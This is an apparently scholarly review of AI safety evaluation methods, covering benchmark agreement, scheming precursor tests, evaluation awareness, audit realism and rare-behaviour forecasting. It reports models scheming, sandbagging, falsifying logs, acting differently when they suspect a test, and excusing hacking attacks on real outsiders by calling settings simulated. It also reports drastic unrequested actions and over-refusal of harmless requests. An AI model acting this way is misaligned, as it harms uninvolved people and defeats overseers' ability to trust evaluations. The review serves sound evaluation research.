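Tests from different research groups agree much less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

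Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and got 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the tests agreed slightly less than expected by chance, but the difference was not significant. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

There are two reasons to give this study's headline figure less weight. Of the 11 models with complete results, ten resisted every InjecAgent attack and Grok fell for one in 50, so InjecAgent could hardly rank them. The AgentDojo results are also odd, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against every attack there but resisted every InjecAgent attack, although both benchmarks test for the same weakness. Li and colleagues think the failures are real, because AgentDojo ranked models consistently across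 four simulated workplaces, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. But a scoring fault, such as a reversed scale, would not change that consistency.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) carried out a more careful audit. They ran up to 22 models from nine developers on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge, using each benchmark's official code. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and says which are unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers the 18 models with results on all three other benchmarks. The table shows four of those models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

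| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. Across all the models available for each pair of tests, the rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Random halves of each benchmark ranked the models almost identically, so these rankings differ because the tests measure different things, not because the tests have too few questions.

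Wang and colleagues didn't expect the benchmarks to agree, since recognising danger, resisting manipulation and refusing to do harm are different things. They worry that a developer might treat any one of these scores as a measure of an agent's overall safety.

How a benchmark calculates its score adds to the problem. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can get a good score by being incompetent. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

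F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.690 without judging any records. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

### Comparing the benchmarks with other outcomes

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark scores were related to three outcomes outside the four benchmarks. These were success at simulated customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing forbidden requests disguised with jailbreaks. They adjusted for each model's general knowledge, measured with the question sets MMLU and GPQA.

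The only clear relationship was between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, which had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that two tests of the same behaviour can agree even when they use different prompts and scoring. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. But the study could easily have missed moderate relationships. With 18 models, the true correlation had to be at least about 0.62 for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

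### Early-warning tests for scheming

Some tests are meant to give early warning of a danger by measuring the skills it would require. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built "precursor" tests for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. These tests measured whether a model could reason about itself and about what other people know. In December, Apollo published tests of scheming itself.

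Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares precursor tests with scheming tests on 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model. Apollo looked for a pair of thresholds such that no model scoring below the precursor threshold would score above the scheming threshold. Some pairs worked, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that almost no model could reach it. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting scheming results, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo judged the precursor tests clearly too unreliable overall for high-stakes decisions.

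The hard tests probably failed because of how Apollo designed them. In one, a model had to write an email containing a word that a filter secretly scrambled. It could succeed only if it checked its own output, which even very capable models often didn't do. A model could therefore score zero on this precursor test and still be able to scheme.

Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with general capability. The correlation for scheming scores was 0.412, which wasn't statistically significant. Apollo thinks its scheming tests partly measure a model's propensity to scheme, which a test of ability alone would miss. Apollo describes the analysis as a research note, less rigorous than a full paper. It recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly where possible.

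### What models say about themselves

Questionnaires are an easy way to measure a trait, but a model's answers may not predict its behaviour well. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that language models have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Earlier studies had used human personality tests, so their poor results could have come from asking about the wrong traits.

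Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about themselves, and each model answered every question 30 times. The answers formed five stable traits, and the questionnaire was excellent by the usual measures of internal consistency. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09.

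Verbosity had the highest correlation between self-report and people's ratings, at 0.40, although its interval included zero. The trait most relevant to safety is guardedness, meaning how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with self-report. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-report placed it far below average on guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average.

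A developer who checked the questionnaire only against another language model could have missed some of this. Self-reports of responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that two automated measures can agree for reasons largely unrelated to what people see.

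The format of the questions may matter as much as the topic. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how often models expressed authoritarian views in four kinds of test. For 14 models, it compared the results of three of the tests with those of the fourth, in which models responded to 1,000 realistic writing requests about political issues.

| Test | Correlation with realistic requests | 95% interval |
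|---|---|---|
| Choosing a level of agreement with a statement | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Discussing the same statement in open text | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Choosing what to do in a described situation | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

Closed questions didn't appear to help predict the realistic responses, while open answers to the same statements seemed fairly useful. The intervals overlap too much to be confident that there is a difference, let alone establish its size. Still, the pattern fits Gringras's finding that switching from multiple choice to written answers can change which model looks best. The UK AI Security Institute has also reported a gap between models' answers and their actions.

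Even the useful tests couldn't replace the realistic one. Einwiller and colleagues used all three to predict how often models would give authoritarian responses to realistic requests. Their predictions were typically off by about 1.3 percentage points, when the actual rates ranged only from about 1 to 8 per cent.

### Few models, and many of them related

Most of these studies cover 10 to 25 models, so their correlations are much less certain than the number of prompts might suggest. Using more prompts would make each model's score more precise but wouldn't increase the number of models being compared.

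Correlations between safety tests are unreliable when they are based on only a few models. Wang and colleagues' first seven models suggested a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

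A high rank correlation can also sound more precise than it is when the group of models is small. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranked eight models under 15 combinations of grading thresholds, and the lowest rank correlation it reports is 0.976. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of eight is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.976, and the same swap in a ranking of five lowers it to 0.9.

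Related models make the uncertainty worse. Suppose a study includes five models from each of two developers, and models from the same developer behave almost alike. If one developer's models do better on both tests, the correlation across the ten models will be strongly positive. But the study has in effect compared only two developers, and the same one would come out ahead on both tests half the time by chance. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on which developer was left out. Researchers should therefore report how their results change when each developer is left out in turn, and include several models of about the same age from different companies.

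### General ability as a shared cause

Two tests can also agree because models that are more capable in general score higher on both. *Safetywashing* (2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. It found that scores on two benchmarks for studying how people might oversee advanced AI had correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 per cent with general capability.

If ability G is the only thing that tests A and B have in common, the correlation between them is:

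r(A, B) = r(A, G) × r(B, G)

Two tests that each have a correlation of 0.8 with ability will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, even if neither measures danger. Petrova and Burden's general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of capability across 19 models, so ability could account for about half of its variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). For ability alone to explain the near-perfect match between WildChat and Petri, both tests would need a correlation of about 0.99 with it. That seems too high, but a combination of ability, newer training methods and overall quality might come close.

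Whether this matters depends on the use. A more able model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes when giving medical advice, which benefits the customer whatever the cause. But it is risky to assume that ability helps everywhere. Among the first 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, those with more general knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40 models, so more knowledgeable models may not be worse in general, though this result doesn't support the idea that they are safer.

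Adjusting for ability is difficult too, because the result depends on the choice of score. R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with MMLU when Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 when they used accuracy on safe records alone. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge and scientific reasoning, so adjusting for them may leave out skills that matter for agents, such as planning and using tools.

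### From agreement to prediction

Tests seem to agree when they measure the same behaviour in a similar format, or when they average many common failings and compare models of different ages. Tests of different behaviours often disagree, and models' descriptions of themselves predict most of their behaviour poorly. These results suggest that scores depend on the setting, at least for agents, but older and newer models may still differ broadly in quality.

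Even strong agreement between tests wouldn't establish that they predict behaviour in use. Suppose that test A has a correlation of a with test B, and that B has a correlation of b with behaviour after release. If all the figures come from the same models, A's correlation with behaviour after release can lie anywhere between:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.6, this range runs from −0.28 to 1. Even if a developer has validated test B against real use and found that test A agrees with it fairly well, test A's ranking of models could still have a slight negative correlation with how they behave in real use.

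The range would be much narrower for WildChat and Petri because they agree so closely, and WildChat has some proven value for predicting production rates. But the evidence for that value comes from five OpenAI models, ranked separately on each behaviour, while the match with Petri covers 11 models ranked on an overall score. We can also infer little from it about the rare, serious misconduct that Petri tests for. Taking prompts from real conversations also doesn't guarantee a good prediction. OpenAI's hard prompts came from real use, yet Williams and colleagues found them worse than deployment simulation at predicting the direction of large changes.

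A ranking also doesn't show how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their size depends on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. If a developer doubled the share of scenarios about blackmail, a model's blackmail score could double without any change in the model. To find out whether the ranking holds in real use, researchers would need to compare it with production data for the same models, ideally from several companies. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that researchers hadn't validated the benchmarks' results against data on real incidents.

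## Do models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

Two tests can agree with each other and both be wrong about real use if a model recognises them as tests and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, but they use the term for several different things:

- A model may be able to identify a test when somebody asks it to.
- It may say, unprompted, that it is probably in a test.
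- It may reason about who is judging it and what they want.
- It may act differently as a result.

Only a change in behaviour makes a forecast wrong. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share s_T of test runs and a share s_D of real conversations. It misbehaves at rate m₁ when it suspects a test and at rate m₀ when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then:

test rate − real rate = (s_T − s_D) × (m₁ − m₀)

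A model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway causes no error in the results. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results can understate or overstate how often it misbehaves in real use. For example, a model might suspect a test in 40 per cent of test runs and never in real use. If it misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when suspicious and 5 per cent otherwise, the test gives a rate of 3.4 per cent when the real rate is 5 per cent. If those two rates are reversed, the test gives 2.6 per cent when the real rate is 1 per cent.

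### How easily GPT-5.2 identifies tests

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, simulated replays of such conversations and six kinds of conventional test. The tests ranged from maths problems to scenarios designed to elicit scheming. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each record and labelled it as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves well) and for reasoning about oversight.

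| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% in alignment tests, none found in ability tests |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It wrongly flagged real conversations as tests mostly when people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

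For the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, so the detector labelled at most about 14 per cent of them as tests. This comparison may make the method look better than it is, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues from replies that an older model wrote, and the mismatch could make it more likely to identify the conversation as a test. GPT-6 Astra often mentioned tests in replays of coding work, but this doesn't seem to be a serious problem for ordinary chat. GPT-5.4 was forecast to mention being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

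Williams and colleagues also had monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and judge whether awareness of being tested had influenced its decisions. The monitors found such influence more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. This is the most relevant of their measurements but also the weakest, because it relies on monitors' opinions about why the model acted as it did rather than comparing its behaviour with and without signs of a test. The result also doesn't show whether the influence made behaviour better or worse.

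### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

Counting how often models say, unprompted, that they are being tested can miss many cases where they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this recognition in the internal activity of six models with public weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair opened with words such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences in activity within the pairs to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along it.

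At the best layer of each model, this score separated real chat prompts from those of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the benchmark prompts showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The correlation between the internal score and what a model wrote never exceeded 0.19, about as low as for random directions.

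That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompts used to calculate it all came from one benchmark, so the models may have recognised them about equally well, leaving little variation to explain. The internal score might also partly reflect differences in topic or style between chat and benchmark prompts.

Heidari and colleagues then pushed the activity of four of the models towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, which made them mention evaluation more often. They didn't measure whether the models behaved better or worse. An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), measured one behaviour, deliberate underperformance. Pushing activity along a similar direction had little effect on it, but changing another type of internal feature had moderate success in restoring the models' performance.

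### Reasoning about the judge

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes models reasoning about oversight or rewards that are not part of a task's scenario. For example, a model given an impossible coding assignment might reason about whether hidden checks will catch a false claim of success. It can do this without deciding whether it is being tested, and it can be wrong about what will be rewarded. A model might recognise an alignment test and still conclude that obeying harmful instructions will earn the best score.

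OpenAI studied a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model's output identified the test as an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stage included no alignment exercises. Reasoning about oversight also increased outside alignment tests, including in capability tests.

More of this reasoning didn't reliably come with better behaviour. The table compares the model late in that stage of training with the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

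| Test | Reasoning about oversight | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In both tests, the two rates rose or fell together. Training changed many things about the model, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the first drop means o3 stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. However, it reports that in earlier experiments, o3's recognition of alignment tests causally affected how often it misbehaved.

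### More harm when the setting seems simulated

After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation to test how other models would behave. In the main simulation, models could complete the exercise only by going outside its permitted scope, and an automated auditor simulated the internet. Anthropic measured the share of runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, the share was 82 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

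The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took these actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the computer systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. The newer models did better partly because they concluded less often that the setting was fake, and partly because they were less likely to do harm when they reached that conclusion.

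A model that is reckless only when it believes it is in a simulation can still be dangerous in real use, because models can mistake real systems for simulated ones, as the original incidents showed. This result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the test exaggerates the danger. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage the mistake, because many training tasks are simulations.

A model's claim that its surroundings are fake may also be an excuse for what it was going to do anyway. Anthropic took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from outside systems during its incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1 per cent of its actions. If a model comes to believe its surroundings are fake because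 it is driven to finish its task, the same could happen in deployment.

The rates are hard to interpret because the auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and the newer models correctly identified the setting as fake. Anthropic had language models write the messages from supposed humans, and a model that detected this would have had good evidence that the setting was fake.

A test can reveal differences between models even when they are told they are being tested. In a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic told each model that it was in a cybersecurity evaluation. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs.

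### Less harm when the task looks like an alignment test

A model that recognises a test may act more recklessly because it believes nobody can get hurt, or more carefully because it believes somebody is checking its conduct. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against scheming before acting, and the rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that some of this improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

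The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its hacking exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how far each model went towards attacking an outsider. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as happens in long tasks when a model has to condense its history.

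Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look much safer here than in Anthropic's replication, where about a third of their runs included severe harm. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different acts, so neither team's figures are general rates for these models.

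In only 2 per cent of runs did Mythos 5's reasoning include the possibility of an alignment test. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified an alignment test. Both figures were much higher for Anthropic's newer models, which rarely or never attacked. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

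The link between suspicion and restraint is only a correlation, and it comes mostly from comparing models that also differ in training and ability. Restraint can also have other causes. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse if an attack were easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. That is more reassuring if they would reason the same way without suspecting a test.

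Suspecting an alignment test is also different from suspecting that the surroundings are fake. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models. It might have attacked less if it had thought the targets were real, but its attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

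### What models say and what they do

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether models stop when they understand the harm. They took the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted a malicious change to somebody's software project. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. For each version, they either let a model continue from the summary for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer.

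After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 clarifications it continued attacking in every run. When the researchers added a section that expressly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

All of the seven models in the main comparison except Opus 5.5 often continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap for just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

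A tester therefore can't find out what a model will do by asking whether it understands the situation. The gap is also evidence against the idea that a model behaves badly in a simulation only because it thinks nobody is at risk. But the continuations were also simulated, and a model might have noticed this while working even if it didn't when answering a single question. Järviniemi and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the main result, since Mythos 5 considered in only 9 per cent of these runs whether its tool results were simulated. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it suspected a simulation too often.

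They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model says it is in a simulation. Models have wrongly said this while attacking real targets, and OpenAI found reasoning about simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic. The advice is good for deciding whether a model has a dangerous tendency, but how often a model behaves badly in a simulation doesn't necessarily predict how often it will do so in use. Good behaviour deserves more caution when a model suspects an alignment test, because the model may be behaving well only because of that suspicion.

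### Making automated audits more realistic

If models can spot tests, one remedy is to make the tests harder to spot. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool.

In the first method, critique refinement, the auditor model drafts several possible actions before each of its turns. A copy of the model under test criticises them, the auditor revises them, and another copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The second method, DISH, runs the model under test inside a real coding product such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in deployment.

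To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the tested model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The ideal result is 50 per cent, which would mean the model chose the audit as often as the real transcript. The table shows the effect of critique refinement on 149 scenarios.

| Model | Audit chosen, standard Petri | Audit chosen, with refinement | Misbehaviour score |
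|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

So even the improved audits were easy to tell from real use. Some of the improvement may have come from tailoring the audits to the judge, since the same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and judged the result.

Unprompted statements about being in a test fell much further. In a separate experiment with eleven rounds of revision, a judge's score for such statements, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.02 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.13 to 0.02 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.19 to under 0.01 for Opus 4.7. The misbehaviour score rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for Haiku and from 0.10 to 0.18 for Sonnet. The rise for Opus, from 0.14 to 0.16, could be chance.

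Refinement also made the scenarios longer, more gradual and less blatant, so these models were not necessarily hiding misbehaviour when they noticed the test. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests but go along with similar ones buried in routine work. GPT-5.5's score in the standard audits came largely from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. The realistic audits usually gave it someone to report to inside the organisation, so it had less reason to take such steps. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5's audits strayed furthest from their original purpose.

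DISH raised the share of audits chosen as more realistic from 9 to 21 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, but it had smaller effects on the other models and barely changed how often models mentioned a test. Adding critique refinement to DISH cut Opus 4.7's score for mentioning a test from 0.31 to 0.01. By contrast, Ahlqvist and colleagues report that measured sabotage fell to near zero in Gram, a similar auditing tool for Gemini agents, after its environments were made more realistic and gave fewer nudges to misbehave. Because both changed, realism may not have caused the drop.

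A model can recognise a test from its subject as well as its details. For example, few programmers ask a model to sabotage a competitor. To remove this clue, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the audit was chosen over the original less than 20 per cent of the time when either technique was used alone, so the simulated surroundings must still have looked unrealistic.

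Another approach is to start from a real session and let the auditor continue it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures the realism of both the original session and the continuation, which shows how much the auditor's additions reduce realism. A third of the real transcripts used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so a judge can't identify an audit just by noticing misbehaviour.

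### Changing only the signs of a test

A tester could isolate the effect of recognition by giving the same model the same task many times and varying only the signs that it is a test. Any difference in behaviour beyond chance would be due to those signs. Anthropic came close to this by editing transcripts of the original incidents and letting the models continue from the same point.

| Model | Edit | What happened |
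|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the outside system was real | It said the system might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went out of bounds just as often (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was live | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal research model | Put a statement that the target was real into its reasoning | It backed off in 100% of runs, up from 5.5% |
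| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | It acted against the company in about 23% of runs |

Modest signs that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did, while an unmistakable statement changed both. Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, so its response depended on whether it had permission. These experiments are better evidence about cause than comparisons between models, but they start from transcripts in which the model had already been working for hours. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the exercise's limits, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if three of its own turns followed the reminder. A model that saw the same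 signs at the start of a task might respond to them more strongly.

The edits also changed whether the target seemed real, not whether anyone seemed to be checking the model's conduct. Because these two beliefs may have opposite effects, an experiment should vary them separately, giving four versions of each task. The tester would need to confirm that the signs changed what the model recognised. A grader should judge the model's actions without seeing its reasoning, because claims that a target is simulated can mislead the grader. The tester would need about 290 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in misbehaviour from 30 to 20 per cent between two versions, nearly twice as many as Anthropic ran per model in its main replication.

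## Can small tests forecast rare behaviour?

A few hundred runs are enough to study behaviour that occurs in a fifth of them. If the behaviour occurs once in a million conversations, a test of that size will almost certainly find nothing, and the tester has to decide what finding nothing means. Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same chance p of showing the behaviour. The chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. A tester who sees no cases can therefore be 95 per cent confident that:

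p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour never appears in 100,000 trials, its rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. That could still mean up to about 300 cases in 10 million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in 10 million would take 30 million trials in which the behaviour never appears. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The chance of it appearing in the simulation would be about 10 per cent.

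Even this limit can be too low. If a grader catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n. The trials may also be less independent than they look. A tester who collects 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has 100,000 replies, but if the behaviour depends entirely on the prompt, those replies amount to only 1,000 independent trials.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester can learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. A model that refuses a request today may comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment:

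1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier query.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

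For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. This pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

In an invented example, a tester measures 1,000 queries and extends the line to 100,000.

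| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two-thirds. Any one of the 1,000 test queries, tried once, would be unlikely to cause a failure, but the worst of 100,000 queries would cause one in about every 60 attempts.

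A deployment can also be risky even if no single query is very risky. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each of n queries causes a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, this is 63 per cent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the chance that a Claude model would give one specific harmful answer, or a key word from it, because this takes much less computation than sampling thousands of full answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. They compared this with a simpler method, which assumes that all the scores follow a normal distribution and extrapolates from their average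 and spread.

| What they forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

Many of the true probabilities were so small that a 50-fold error would make little practical difference. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten in 72 per cent of cases. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and this forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

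The researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts and tested whether each would make Claude choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The tail method's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. When no test prompt had made the bad answer the likelier choice, which is when a forecast matters most, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

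All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool, but they acknowledge that real attackers adapt and customers find new uses. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries. They expect the linear trend to hold for billions of queries, but nobody has checked this.

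### A later test on real prompts

The method did worse on prompts that people had written. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

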